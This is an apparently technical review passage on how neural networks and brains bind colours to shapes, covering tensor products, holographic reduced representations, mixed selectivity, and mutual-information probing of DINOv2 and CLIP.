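When b is close to 0, identification is nearly perfect and generalization is at chance. At b = ½, both probabilities are 0.75, which is the maximum for generalization. Increasing b further makes both worse, so the trade-off exists only between 0 and ½. If some regions of the stimulus space are more crowded than others, b varies from probe to probe, and p_S falls by the variance of b.

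With n stimuli, and the same b for every probe, identification becomes

p_I = (1 − (1 − b)ⁿ) / (nb)

At b = ½, this gives 0.75 for two stimuli, 0.47 for four and 0.25 for eight. At b = 0.1, it gives 0.95, 0.86 and 0.71. When n is large, about bn stimuli are in range and the model picks among them at random, so its accuracy is close to 1/(bn). Nurisso and colleagues call this a "1/n collapse". Chance accuracy is 1/n, so for large n the model's accuracy stays at about 1/b times chance.

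The derivation depends on the model having limited resolution. Nurisso and colleagues note that if similarity decays exponentially and the model can compute it exactly, making the decay steeper brings both p_S and p_I towards 1. Even a tiny similarity then determines the choice if it is much larger than the others. The conflict appears when the model cannot compare very small similarities because of noise, rounding, or a ReLU that sets negative values to zero.

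Their two-stimulus curve is "universal" only in the sense that it is the same for all stimulus spaces in which b doesn't vary. It still changes with the shape of the similarity function. For stimuli on a circle whose similarity declines linearly to zero, their formulas give p_S ≈ 0.80 and p_I ≈ 0.85 at b = ½. Both values are better than those at the best generalization point of the all-or-nothing version, so the original curve is not an upper limit for all systems.

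Nurisso and colleagues state that their model assumes non-compositional representations, which is its most important restriction for the question of binding. The model compares whole stimuli by a single distance and has no separate codes for colour and shape. The formula therefore describes what is lost by representing similar stimuli similarly, and applying it to a choice between feature units and conjunction units is an analogy.

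Their closest test of the theory used a small network with 50 stimuli and 10 hidden units. When they trained it only to reproduce its input, identification improved but generalization did not. When they trained it to judge similarity on a circle, both improved at first, then generalization declined while identification kept rising. The path of these two measures came close to the curve for linearly declining similarity. Oddly, training on similarity ended up reducing p_S, possibly because the training used three stimuli at a time, for which the best b under the all-or-nothing formula is about 0.38 instead of 0.5.

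The tests on larger networks are less conclusive. Nurisso and colleagues fine-tuned an image classifier, ResNet-50, on photographs of birds to identify the species and to judge which of two species was evolutionarily closer to a third, and they varied the weight given to each task. Giving more weight to evolutionary similarity improved generalization and reduced identification accuracy. This fits the theory, but one would often expect a trade-off like this when weight shifts from one objective to another, whatever the cause.

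They also gave three small language models the birth years of two people and asked who was born closest to a given year. Accuracy declined as the given year got farther from both birth years, which suggested a resolution of about 70 to 80 years. Two vision-language models showed a similar decline with distance in a task about positions in a picture. These results support the assumption of limited resolution, but the experiments with these models measured only similarity judgments, so they don't test whether better generalization makes identification worse.

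### Codes between the extremes

Neuroscientists have studied a related choice in single neurons. Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013), in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, describe neurons in the prefrontal cortex that respond to mixtures of several aspects of a task. The mixing is linear if a neuron's response to a combination is the sum of its responses to the parts. Otherwise the neuron has nonlinear mixed selectivity, which is the previous section's interaction term in a single cell. A neuron that responds to only one combination of features is an extreme case of nonlinear mixed selectivity.

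Nonlinear mixing allows more linear readouts. If a neuron computes a product of colour and shape, like the extra unit that told the two scenes apart, a weighted sum can separate red squares and blue circles from red circles and blue squares, which isn't possible with the semi-local code. Johnston, Palmer and Freedman (2020), in *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation*, argue that conjunctive coding also helps the brain transmit information reliably with unreliable neurons.

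But a code that separates every combination may not transfer. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, measured separation and transfer in the same neurons. They treat the average activity in each experimental condition as a point, with one coordinate per neuron, and consider every way of dividing the conditions into two equal groups. Shattering dimensionality is the accuracy of a linear decoder averaged over all these divisions. Cross-condition generalization performance is a decoder's accuracy on conditions left out of its training, as in the transfer test for compositionality.

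A small example shows how the two measures are related. Let c be +1 for red and −1 for blue, and let s be +1 for square and −1 for circle. Three units have activities c, s and δcs, where δ sets the strength of the interaction. At δ = 0, the four kinds of object lie at the corners of a square, as in a purely additive code. At δ = 1, all four are equally far apart, as when each kind has its own unit.

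A colour decoder trained on squares has weights of 1 on the first unit, 0 on the second and δ on the third. The table shows the distance of the points from the decoders' boundaries. The larger the distance, the more noise it takes to cause an error.

| δ | Colour of circles, after training on squares | Red square or blue circle versus the other two |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.91 | 0.25 |
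| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 |

Without noise, both decoders are perfect for any δ between 0 and 1. If each unit has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.25, then at δ = 0.5 the transferred colour decoder is right more than 99 per cent of the time and the other decoder about 98 per cent. A stronger interaction still makes transfer less tolerant of noise, but a code can do well on both measures without maximising either.

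Bernardi and colleagues found this kind of compromise in two monkeys. The monkeys saw one of four images at a time and had to release a button or keep holding it. Correct responses to two of the images earned a reward. Every 50 to 70 trials, the rules for all four images changed without warning. The four images under two sets of rules made eight conditions, which can be divided into two groups of four in 35 ways. The experimenters recorded 1,378 neurons in the hippocampus and two prefrontal areas.

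Just before the monkeys' neurons responded to a new image, shattering dimensionality was between 0.70 and 0.75 in the three areas, where 0.5 is chance. Decoders for the current set of rules and for the value of the last reward also transferred to new conditions in all three. Bernardi and colleagues tuned purely additive codes to match this transfer, and in every simulation these codes had a lower shattering dimensionality than the neurons did. After the image appeared, shattering dimensionality rose to almost 0.9. In one prefrontal area, a decoder could then identify the set of rules with about 0.9 accuracy, but it performed at chance in new conditions. The set of rules was therefore decodable in that area but not represented in a reusable way.

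Transfer also declined when the monkeys made errors, while the decline in ordinary decoding was not statistically significant. Bernardi and colleagues take this as a sign that the geometry matters for behaviour. But in the two prefrontal areas, the average declines were similar, 0.07 for transfer and 0.05 to 0.06 for decoding. The decoding estimates were less precise, so the comparison gives little evidence about which property the monkeys relied on.

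Training can produce a similar compromise in artificial networks. Bernardi and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers to report whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 8 was odd or even and whether it was larger than 4. In the last hidden layer, shattering dimensionality was 0.96, so a linear decoder could learn almost any division of the digits. But decoders trained on some digits generalized to the others significantly better than chance only for the two divisions that the network had learned to report.

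These results show that greater separability does not have to ruin transfer. But only a few features transferred, while nearly all the divisions were decodable, so the code was only partly reusable. The monkeys and the network also dealt with one image at a time, so high shattering dimensionality shows that their codes contained interactions, but not that they could hold several objects at once without confusing them.

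Frankland and colleagues expect long practice to produce dedicated codes for frequent combinations, but learning can also make a code more reusable. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* compared how neurons encoded context in two sets of stimuli with different colours. Early in learning, neurons that distinguished the contexts in one set tended not to do so in the other. By the end, their preferences were correlated across the sets (r = 0.37), and a decoder trained on one set worked on the other.

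## Codes that keep features reusable and still record their pairing

A code can use the same vector for red in every scene and still record which object is red. Before adding the objects' vectors together, it has to transform the red vector according to what the red belongs to. Some proposals use a separate matrix for each object, and others multiply the red vector with the vector for another feature.

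### Matrix binding

Wattenberg and Viégas describe a simple way to store an ordered pair of vectors, x and y, in one vector of the same length:

r = Ax + By

A and B are two different fixed matrices. Each acts as a slot that holds data for later retrieval. Suppose slot A holds the features of the object on the left and slot B those of the object on the right. Writing "red" for the vector v(red), and so on, the two scenes become

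r₁ = A(red + square) + B(blue + circle)

r₂ = A(red + circle) + B(blue + square)

and the difference between them is

r₁ − r₂ = (A − B)(square − circle).

If A and B are the same matrix, the difference is zero and the code is a bag of features again. If they are random rotations, the difference is almost certainly nonzero, and A·red and B·red are nearly perpendicular to each other and to the other transformed features. The inner product of r with A·red then indicates whether the left object is red, and the inner product of r with (A + B)·red indicates whether either object is red. The original vector for red no longer works as a probe, and a sparse autoencoder may represent A·red and B·red as unrelated features.

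A weighted sum can also detect a red square on the left. Slot A holds only one object, so it is enough to add its readings for red and square and apply a threshold. But no weighted sum can detect a red square in either slot. A red square and a blue circle can be arranged in two ways, and so can a red circle and a blue square. Each pair of scenes contains every combination of slot and feature exactly once, so any weighted sum has the same total for each pair. It therefore can't be above a threshold for both scenes with a red square and below it for both scenes without one. A non-linear decoder can detect a red square in either slot by checking each slot separately and combining the results.

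With eight colours and eight shapes, two slots need 2 × 16 = 32 dimensions to be read without error. Fewer can be enough if some interference is acceptable. A third object needs a third matrix, because if two objects shared a slot, the code would no longer record which colour went with which shape.

Wattenberg and Viégas point out that attention in a transformer does something similar when it adds transformed information from other tokens to a token's vector. The match is not exact, because transformers also apply non-linear operations, their matrices may not keep the slots nearly perpendicular, and each attention head's matrix has low rank, so it maps many directions to zero and loses any features along them. The slots don't have to be locations. Some language models appear to link entities to attributes with abstract tags called binding IDs.

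The scheme can also store nested structures. If a parent's vector is M₁c₁ + M₂c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are the vectors of its two children, each child's vector can be built from its own children by the same formula. The order of matrix multiplication generally matters, so the first child of the second child is transformed differently (by M₂M₁) from the second child of the first (by M₁M₂).

### Tensor products

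Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, proposed binding two vectors by multiplying every entry of one with every entry of the other. For a vector a with n entries and a vector b with m entries, the tensor product a⊗b is the list of all nm products aᵢbⱼ. The two scenes become

T₁ = red⊗square + blue⊗circle

T₂ = red⊗circle + blue⊗square

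and the difference between them is

T₁ − T₂ = (red − blue)⊗(square − circle).

A tensor product is zero only if one of its factors is zero, so the scenes get different vectors as long as the vectors for red and blue differ and the vectors for square and circle differ.

To read such a code, one can use the fact that the inner product of two tensor products is the product of the inner products of their parts:

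⟨a⊗b, c⊗d⟩ = ⟨a, c⟩⟨b, d⟩

Suppose the eight colours have mutually perpendicular vectors of length one, and so do the eight shapes. A sum of feature vectors needs 16 dimensions and the tensor product 8 × 8 = 64. Two kinds of linear probe work on these 64 numbers:

- ⟨T, red⊗square⟩ is the number of red squares in the scene, which is 1 for T₁ and 0 for T₂.
- ⟨T, red⊗(the sum of all eight shape vectors)⟩ is the number of red objects, which is 1 for both.

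To recover the colour of the square from the code, we take the inner product with "square" on the shape side only, an operation called unbinding. For T₁, this gives red⟨square, square⟩ + blue⟨circle, square⟩, which is red. For T₂, it gives blue.

Smolensky wanted to represent sentences and other symbolic structures, partly in response to Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn's argument that neural networks could not do so adequately. In these tensor products, one factor is a role and the other is its filler. Lewis (2024), in *Grounded learning for compositional vector semantics*, writes "Junpa loves Jen" as Junpa⊗agent + Jen⊗patient + loves⊗verb. Unbinding "agent" returns Junpa. Matrix binding is closely related, because a linear map can compress slot₁⊗x + slot₂⊗y into Ax + By, which has fewer dimensions.

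Retrieval is exact as long as the structure does not exceed the network's capacity. Eight dimensions, for example, allow at most eight linearly independent role vectors. With a ninth role, some retrievals can return a mixture of fillers. Smolensky describes this decline in accuracy as graceful.

But a code can have readable features without reusing them. If every feature has its own unit, the tensor product has one unit for each conjunction, so it is the local code from Thorpe's list. Choosing other perpendicular vectors for the features only rotates that code. A colour probe trained only on squares therefore fails on circles here too. Its weights end up proportional to (red − blue)⊗square, which is perpendicular to both red⊗circle and blue⊗circle.

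One remedy is to let the shape vectors overlap. If ⟨square, circle⟩ = 0.5, the probe responds to circles half as strongly as to squares. But if the colour vectors overlap by the same amount, the distance between T₁ and T₂ falls from 2 to 1, so noise is more likely to cause one pairing to be mistaken for the other.

Another remedy is to keep the separate features alongside the products. Each object then contributes its colour to one block of units, its shape to a second and colour⊗shape to a third, giving 8 + 8 + 64 = 80 dimensions. The extra 16 dimensions add no information, because the 64 products already determine how many objects have each feature. But they make red squares and red circles more similar, so a colour probe trained on squares also responds to circles, though half as strongly. The three-unit code with activities c, s and δcs is a small version of this code.

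### What multiplication adds

In a sum of feature vectors, changing an object's colour from red to blue changes the total by blue − red, whatever its shape. In a tensor product, the change is (blue − red)⊗square for a square and (blue − red)⊗circle for a circle. The effect of a colour depends on the shape it is paired with, and this dependence preserves the pairing.

Adding feature vectors is enough to bind them when there is one object, but not when there are two. Hiratani and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Optimal quadratic binding for relational reasoning in vector symbolic neural architectures*, note that one can bind a single pair by adding its vectors and recover either one by subtracting the other. For a red square, subtracting "square" leaves exactly "red". For a red square and a blue circle, the same subtraction leaves red + blue + circle, which doesn't show whether the square was red or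 blue.

An ordinary ReLU layer can compute the interaction between two binary features without multiplying them. If r is 1 for red objects and 0 for others, and s is 1 for square objects and 0 for others, then r × s equals ReLU(r + s − 1), because both are 1 for a red square and 0 for any other object. The layer can do this only if it has access to each object's features separately, as it might through spatial tokens. Uselis and colleagues' product formulas may therefore describe what a trained network computes even if no part of it is built to multiply.

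### Circular convolution

Tensor products become large when the vectors are long. Tony Plate's holographic reduced representations avoid this by compressing the N² products of two N-dimensional vectors into N numbers. The operation is circular convolution, written a⊛b. Entry k of the result is

(a⊛b)ₖ = the sum of aᵢbₖ₋ᵢ over all i

where the index k − i wraps around when it falls below zero. With three entries numbered 0, 1 and 2, for example, entry 0 is a₀b₀ + a₁b₂ + a₂b₁. The two scenes now differ by (red − blue)⊛(square − circle), which for random vectors is almost never zero.

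Plate's and Smolensky's schemes belong to a family called vector symbolic architectures, which bind vectors into pairs and usually represent a set of pairs by adding them up. Pairs bound by circular convolution can be unbound with a related operation called circular correlation. Using it to retrieve the colour of the square gives red plus noise, some from compressing the products and some from the other object.

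Hiratani and Sompolinsky calculated the noise for vectors whose random entries have variance 1. When one vector holds L pairs, the average squared error in each entry of the answer is L + 2/N. With two objects, the squared error is about twice the signal's variance. This is too noisy to use directly, so the system compares the answer with a dictionary of known vectors and picks the closest match. This works because the signal adds up across the entries while much of the noise cancels out.

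For two objects, eight possible colours and N = 64, the dictionary method returns a wrong colour about 1 per cent of the time according to their approximate formula, which is less reliable for so few pairs. An error-free tensor product also needs 64 dimensions, so convolution has an advantage only with larger vocabularies. With 1,000 roles and 1,000 fillers, a tensor product of perpendicular vectors would need a million entries. Convolution could hold seven pairs in 1,000 entries with a negligible error rate, according to the same formula.

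Probes for features and conjunctions become noisy in the same way. The probe for a red square compares the scene's vector with red⊛square, and the probe for red compares it with red⊛(the sum of the shape vectors). If there are fewer dimensions than conjunctions, the conjunctions' vectors can't all be independent, so some interference is unavoidable.

A better formula would not remove this limitation. Hiratani and Sompolinsky studied a large class of codes that store weighted sums of products in M numbers. When the number of pairs, L, is large, the squared error of an unbiased code in this class can't be much lower than LN/M, so halving the error requires about twice as many numbers. They found a more accurate method for small L, based on an eight-dimensional number system called the octonions. But with many pairs, randomly chosen weights worked about as well as octonions or convolution. There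 is therefore little reason to expect a trained network that binds by multiplication to learn Plate's formula in particular.

### Coarse-coded conjunctions

A network may also need far fewer conjunction units than there are conjunctions if each unit responds to several of them. O'Reilly and Busby (2001), in *Generalizable Relational Binding from Coarse-coded Distributed Representations*, call such units coarse-coded. Their example has six ordinary feature units, one for each of three colours and three shapes, plus one unit that switches on for a red circle, a green square or a blue triangle.

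If two objects differ in both colour and shape, there are 18 possible scenes, which form nine pairs with the same features. The added unit tells the scenes apart in every pair. These are three of the nine:

| Scene | Added unit | Scene with the features re-paired | Added unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red square, green circle | 0 | Red circle, green square | 1 |
| Red square, blue circle | 0 | Red circle, blue square | 1 |
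| Red square, blue triangle | 1 | Red triangle, blue square | 0 |

The scenes are now distinguishable, but a linear probe still can't detect a red square. The added unit's weight would have to be negative for the top two rows of the table, where an active unit means there is no red square, and positive for the bottom row, where it means there is one. A decoder has to take the other features into account to interpret the unit. A linear probe for a conjunction can therefore fail even when the binding information is present.

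A single on-off unit is no longer enough with four colours and four shapes, but a single graded unit is. It can even handle eight colours and eight shapes if each set is numbered from 1 to 8 and the unit adds up colour number × shape number over the objects. For two objects with different colours i and k and different shapes j and l, the totals for the two pairings differ by (i − k)(j − l), which is never zero. The code needs only 17 dimensions, but it is fragile because the totals can be as close as 113 and 112. It can also fail with three objects. Pairing colours 1, 2 and 3 with shapes 2, 1 and 3 gives a total of 13, as does pairing them with shapes 1, 3 and 2.

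O'Reilly and Busby expect realistic networks to use many overlapping units, each sensitive to low-order conjunctions, meaning combinations of only a few features. When objects have more than two properties, such codes can need far fewer units than a code for every full combination. For objects with four properties, for instance, one could store a tensor product for each pair of properties instead of one product of all four.

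| Code | Dimensions for 8 colours and 8 shapes | Dimensions for four properties with ten values each | Number of four-property objects at which pairings can be lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of features | 16 | 40 | 2 |
| Two matrix slots | 32 | 80 | 3 |
| Products of every two properties | 64 | 600 | 4 |
| Product of all properties | 64 | 10,000 | none |

The pairwise products fail when two scenes contain different objects but the same pairs of properties. For example, suppose a scene contains a small red square, a large red circle, a small blue circle and a large blue square. If each square becomes a circle and each circle a square, the scene has four new combinations of size, color and shape, but every combination of two properties still occurs exactly once.

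Cer and O'Reilly, in *Neural Mechanisms of Binding in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, calculated how compact a code could be in principle. If N objects each have D properties with F possible values, N × D × log₂F on-off units have enough patterns to give every scene its own. Four objects with 32 properties each and 16 possible values per property would need 512 units. A separate unit for every conjunction would require more than 10³⁸ units for just one object. But they acknowledge that their number is a lower bound and doesn't establish that a fixed set of connections could produce the code. It also doesn't guarantee that later layers could read the code easily.

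O'Reilly and Busby therefore trained a network to see whether it could learn such a code. Its input was a four-by-four grid with eight feature units at each location. Each object activated two of the eight, which allowed 28 different objects. Each input contained two objects, and the network was trained to output what was at a location, where an object was or how the two objects were arranged, depending on the question. It had 200 hidden units for 62,400 possible inputs.

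Many hidden units responded to low-order conjunctions of object, location and relation. Others responded to a location regardless of the object there, or to an object's features regardless of location. When familiar objects appeared in new locations, the network answered about 95 per cent of questions correctly after training on about a quarter of the possible inputs, and about 80 per cent after training on about a tenth. For two objects it had never seen, made from familiar features, its accuracy did not rise above about 85 per cent.

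These results count against the claim that conjunctive units can't generalise. However, the input grid already kept the two objects apart, so the network only had to preserve their binding, not recover it from a mixture. The learning algorithm also mattered. The network used Leabra, which makes units compete with one another, and a comparable algorithm without this competition generalised about half as well.

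### The independence objection

Some cognitive scientists argue that products don't leave their parts independent enough. *A Phone in a Basket Looks Like a Knife in a Cup* defines role-filler independence as the ability to bind any entity to a role while preserving the identity of both, so "cat" should mean the same whether the cat is on the mat or under it.

Multiplying two vectors makes the parts less obvious, but they are still recoverable. *Second-Order Systematicity of Associative Learning* compares two ways of combining (0.1, 0.3, 0.2) with (0.7, 0.4, 0.6). Placing them end to end keeps all six numbers. Multiplying each entry of one by each entry of the other gives nine numbers, from 0.04 to 0.21, none of which occurs in the original vectors. But when the nine products are arranged in a grid, the rows are in the ratio 1 : 3 : 2, like the entries of the first vector, and the columns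 are in the ratio 7 : 4 : 6, like those of the second.

Martin and Doumas (2019), in *Tensors and compositionality in neural systems*, make a more serious objection, which concerns similarity. By the rule for inner products,

⟨fuzzy⊗cactus, fuzzy⊗penguin⟩ = ⟨fuzzy, fuzzy⟩⟨cactus, penguin⟩ = ⟨cactus, penguin⟩.

With tensor product binding, if cacti and penguins have nearly perpendicular vectors, so do fuzzy cacti and fuzzy penguins, despite their shared fuzziness. Martin and Doumas found in two behavioural experiments that people's similarity judgments don't follow this pattern. People judged things that shared a role to be similar, even when they judged the same things to be dissimilar in isolation. Martin and Doumas conclude that neural systems that bind with tensor products can't approximate how people represent compositional information.

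Earlier research is consistent with this. Jones and Love (2006), in *Beyond common features*, found that objects seem more similar when they take part in the same kind of relation, especially when they play the same role in it.

Lewis replies that the result depends on what one multiplies. Instead of binding "fluffy" directly to "cat", one can bind each word to its grammatical role and add the results:

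fluffy cat = (fluffy⊗adjective + cat⊗noun) / √2

If the two role vectors are perpendicular, the similarity between a fluffy cat and a fluffy dog is ½(1 + ⟨cat, dog⟩). Lewis assumes that cats and dogs have a similarity of 0.5, which "fluffy" raises to 0.75. By the same formula, the similarity between a fuzzy cactus and a fuzzy penguin would rise from 0 to 0.5. So a tensor-product code can match the pattern in people's judgments.

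However, this version no longer links a particular adjective to a particular noun. Apart from the scaling factor, the vector for a fluffy cat and a smooth dog would be (fluffy + smooth)⊗adjective + (cat + dog)⊗noun, which is also the vector for a smooth cat and a fluffy dog. Lewis's formula resolves the objection about similarity for a single phrase, but the original binding problem returns when two phrases are added together.

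The code that keeps separate features alongside their products avoids both problems. If the three blocks have equal weight, the similarity between two fuzzy things is (1 + 2ρ)/3, where ρ is the similarity between the things themselves. For the cactus and the penguin, this raises the similarity from 0, its value with products alone, to one third. If only one of them is fuzzy, the product block still records which one. The experiments are therefore evidence against codes that consist only of products, but not against using products for binding.

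The objection also assumes that people judge similarity by comparing whole vectors. They might instead retrieve "fuzzy" from both representations and count it as a shared feature, which a pure tensor product would allow. A shared word also shouldn't always increase similarity. Lewis notes that "bright" doesn't make a light and a student more alike, and that opening a book is quite different from opening a jar. A matrix for "pet" can turn a typical fish into something like a goldfish while leaving cats and dogs mostly unchanged. Adding a fixed "pet" vector can't do this.

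Brain data do little to distinguish these codes. Lalisse (2021), in *Distributed neural encoding of binding to thematic roles*, reanalysed recordings from a study of how the brain represents who did what to whom in a sentence. The patterns that linked entities to their roles overlapped in space and were not perpendicular. This result is compatible with tensor products whose role vectors overlap, but also with several other schemes.

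### Binding by synchrony

Another way to keep features independent is to bind them through time. In theories of neural synchrony, the neurons for red and square fire together, and those for blue and circle fire together at a different moment. The neuron for red can then be reused for any red object and still represent red. *Analogy, explanation, and proof* builds on LISA, a model of reasoning that links roles to fillers in this way. Cer and O'Reilly object that such links disappear when the firing stops, that small timing errors could scramble them, and that downstream neurons would need an extra mechanism to decode them. They add that the supporting recordings show synchrony only after averaging over many trials, so it might be a by-product of another process. Some theories of cognition still use synchrony, including the account of reasoning in *Fluid Intelligence Emerges from Representing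 Relations*, but whether the brain uses it to bind features remains disputed.

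## Measuring how much binding information a representation holds

Researchers designed the codes in the previous section by hand, so we can tell from each code's formula whether it preserves the pairing. A trained network has no such formula, and its vectors may preserve the pairing only in part. We can still ask how much uncertainty about the objects remains once we know the vector.

### Binding information in bits

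Huang and colleagues answer this with mutual information. The entropy H(O) is the uncertainty about the object code before anyone looks at the representation. If all object codes are equally likely, H(O) is the base-2 logarithm of their number. H(O|Z) is the average uncertainty that an ideal decoder still has after receiving the representation Z. Binding information is the difference:

I(O;Z) = H(O) − H(O|Z)

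For the two pictures of a square and a circle, H(O) is 1 bit. A tensor product resolves that bit, but a plain sum of feature vectors leaves it unresolved and so has no binding information.

In most datasets the features also vary from scene to scene, and knowing them narrows down the possible objects. A bag of features would then score above zero without recording any pairing. Conditional binding information removes this credit:

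I(O;Z|F) = I(O;Z) − I(F;Z)

The subtraction is valid because O determines F, so any information about O is either information about F or information about which of the objects compatible with F are present. A representation can hold at most H(O|F) = H(O) − H(F) of the second kind, and Huang and colleagues report their results as a percentage of this maximum.

Nobody can calculate H(O|Z) directly for a real network. Instead, one trains a probe that assigns a probability q(o|z) to every object code o, given the vector z. Its cross-entropy loss, L, is the average of −log₂ q(o|z), which is large if the probe considers the true object code unlikely. This loss has two parts:

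L = H(O|Z) + D

D measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the correct ones, and it is never negative. The loss L is therefore at least H(O|Z), so the estimate H(O) − L is at most the true binding information. A better probe lowers L and raises the estimate toward the true value.

The conditional version is less safe because it subtracts one estimate from another. The result is too low if the object probe is weak and too high if the feature probe is weak. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, point out that the difference between two probe losses can be negative even when the true quantity cannot.

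### The ColorShape experiment

The main dataset, ColorShape, combines eight colours with eight shapes, giving 64 kinds of object. For each image, Huang and colleagues drew six colours and six shapes at random. They then chose 18 of the 36 possible objects so that each of those colours and shapes occurred, and scattered them without overlap. They trained the probes on 39,200 images and tested them on 9,800 images whose feature codes and object codes did not occur in training.

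The test set has 131 possible feature codes, each compatible with about 8 billion object codes. The entropy is therefore H(F) = 7.0 bits for the feature codes and H(O) = 39.9 bits for the object codes, so the pairing of features into objects accounts for the remaining 32.9 bits.

The network was DINOv2-Large, a vision transformer that Meta trained on unlabeled images. Huang and colleagues applied three kinds of probe to its summary token. One was a quadratic probe, which computes a weighted sum of products of pairs of inputs, and another was a deep network with four layers of 1,024 units. For the spatial tokens they used an attention probe, which scores each token, takes an average weighted toward the high-scoring tokens, and applies a quadratic readout to that average.

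An object code has too many possible values for one classifier, so each kind of object had its own probe. Each probe also received the correct labels for the objects earlier in the list. L is the sum of the probes' losses.

| Vectors and probe | Object errors removed | L (bits) | Binding information (bits) | Conditional binding information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary token, linear | 37.4% | 34.2 | 5.7 | 0.3 bits (0.8%) |
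| Summary token, quadratic | 63.0% | 22.0 | 17.9 | 12.5 bits (37.9%) |
| Summary token, deep | 64.4% | 20.6 | 19.4 | 13.9 bits (42.4%) |
| Spatial tokens, attention | 96.8% | 3.1 | 36.8 | 31.0 bits (94.1%) |

The first column of results compares each probe with a baseline that always answers "absent", which is right 71.9 per cent of the time. On the summary token, deep probes made 91 per cent fewer errors than this baseline for single features and 64 per cent fewer for objects.

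The quadratic probe illustrates how the conditional figures are calculated. Its object loss is 22.0 bits, so it recovers 39.9 − 22.0 = 17.9 bits about the objects. Quadratic probes for the features have a loss of 1.6 bits and recover 7.0 − 1.6 = 5.4 bits. The difference is 12.5 bits, or 38 per cent of the 32.9 bits. Weak feature probes can make this result too high by at most their loss of 1.6 bits, or about five percentage points, but there is no comparable limit on how far it may be too low.

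Huang and colleagues also tried a quadratic probe with shared weights. The probes for a red square and a red circle used the same weights for red, and those for a red square and a blue square used the same weights for square. With a sixth of the parameters, this probe had a loss of 24.4 bits, which still gives about 10 bits of conditional binding information. Much of the pairing in the summary token therefore fits a product of a colour part and a shape part, as in tensor product codes.

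### Why fewer errors can come with almost no extra information

The linear probe removed more than a third of the object errors, but its conditional binding information is close to zero. These results are consistent because the two measures use different baselines.

A probe that gives every object the same probability, 18/64, has a loss of about 54.9 bits. The linear probe's loss is 20.7 bits lower. But H(O) is only 39.9 bits, because the images follow rules, such as always having 18 objects and never more than six colours. Someone who knew the rules and the earlier labels could save 15 of the 20.7 bits without looking at the image. Only the remaining 5.7 bits count toward binding information, and the calculation then subtracts the 5.4 bits that good feature probes recover.

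Knowing which features are present does not by itself reduce the number of errors. It rules out the 28 kinds of object whose colour or shape is missing, but a probe that always answers "absent" already gets those right. Each of the other 36 is present about half the time, so guessing still gets 18 of them wrong on average.

The earlier labels help somewhat more. Someone guessing the colour of each card in a shuffled pack of 18 red and 18 black cards before turning it over does best by naming the colour with more cards left, which is right about 21.3 times instead of 18. Similarly, someone who knew all the features and the earlier labels, but had no other information from the image, could remove about 18 per cent of the object errors.

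The linear probe removed 37 per cent, so it must have picked up some of the pairing as well. Its score in bits is low partly because it recovers features poorly. Linear feature probes recover only 2.6 bits, but Huang and colleagues subtracted the quadratic probes' 5.4 bits from every object probe's total on the summary token. Subtracting 2.6 instead would leave 3.1 bits, or about 9 per cent. The reported 0.8 per cent means that a linear object probe recovers hardly more information in total than a good set of feature probes, not that a linear readout can recover almost none of the pairing.

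To avoid the complication of the earlier labels, Huang and colleagues withheld them in a further test, and the quadratic probes still removed 51 per cent of the object errors. The features alone can't remove any of these errors, so this result is the most direct evidence that the summary token preserves some of the pairing.

### Occlusion and photographs

For their other datasets, Huang and colleagues joined the summary token to the average of the spatial tokens, so these results are not comparable with the 94 per cent from the full set of tokens.

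CLEVR consists of computer-generated scenes of simple solids. Lowering the camera makes the objects hide one another more often. In scenes with four colours and three shapes, the conditional binding information in DINOv2-Large fell steadily from 58.7 per cent at the highest camera position to 45.0 per cent at the lowest. Occlusion probably explains much of this decline, but a lower camera also changes the perspective and brings objects closer together in the image.

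Visual Genome is a collection of photographs in which people have labelled objects and their attributes. Huang and colleagues paired the 20 most frequent kinds of object with either 20 colours or the 20 most frequent attributes.

| Model | ColorShape (7 colours, 7 shapes) | CLEVR | Photographs, colours | Photographs, frequent attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | 41.8% | 61.0% | 41.8% | 47.0% |
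| CLIP, 224-pixel images | 47.7% | 68.1% | 45.8% | 39.9% |
| CLIP, 336-pixel images | 56.4% | 68.5% | 46.4% | 45.6% |

CLIP has more conditional binding information than DINOv2 in three of the four columns. Larger input images help CLIP on every dataset, though by only 0.4 points on CLEVR.

The figures for photographs depend on stronger assumptions. Nobody controls which objects occur together in a photograph, so Huang and colleagues estimated the initial uncertainty as if each kind of object occurred independently. If some objects tend to appear together, this can overstate the uncertainty, and the probes' scores then include information about which objects usually co-occur. A missing attribute label also counts as a value, so a probe may score well partly by predicting which attributes annotators tend to label. The similar percentages for photographs and ColorShape are therefore weak evidence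 that binding is equally hard in both.

### Present, readable and used

Someone who reports that a model "represents" a pairing may be making any of four claims, which call for different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The information is present | Some decoder does better than the features alone allow |
| It is linearly readable | A linear probe does so |
| The model can read it | The operations that follow in the model could extract it |
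| The model uses it | Changing the information changes the model's behaviour in the expected way |

Containing binding information is a weak property of a representation, because the image itself contains all of it. Huang and colleagues prove that no layer can have more than the layer before it. Pimentel and colleagues make the same point about BERT, an early language model: if different sentences always produce different vectors, the vectors contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentences do. If every ColorShape image had its own summary vector, that vector would contain all 39.9 bits, however hard they were to extract.

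Huang and colleagues conclude that the summary token encodes less than half of the binding information, but this assumes that their deep probe found nearly all of it. A safer conclusion is that a probe of this size, trained on 39,200 images, could extract less than half of it. That is still informative, because later layers and anything else that uses the embedding are also limited in what they can extract.

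Linear readability matters if the next computation is linear. CLIP, for example, compares an image with a caption by taking an inner product, which is a weighted sum of the image embedding's entries. Information that only a quadratic probe can extract may be useless for that comparison. Attention inside a transformer is less restricted, because it multiplies the vectors of pairs of tokens. DINOv2 has no layer after its final summary token, so whether information in that token can be used depends on the system it is connected to.

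None of the ColorShape results show use. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their probes measure decodable information, which the model may ignore.

### Could the probe be doing the binding?

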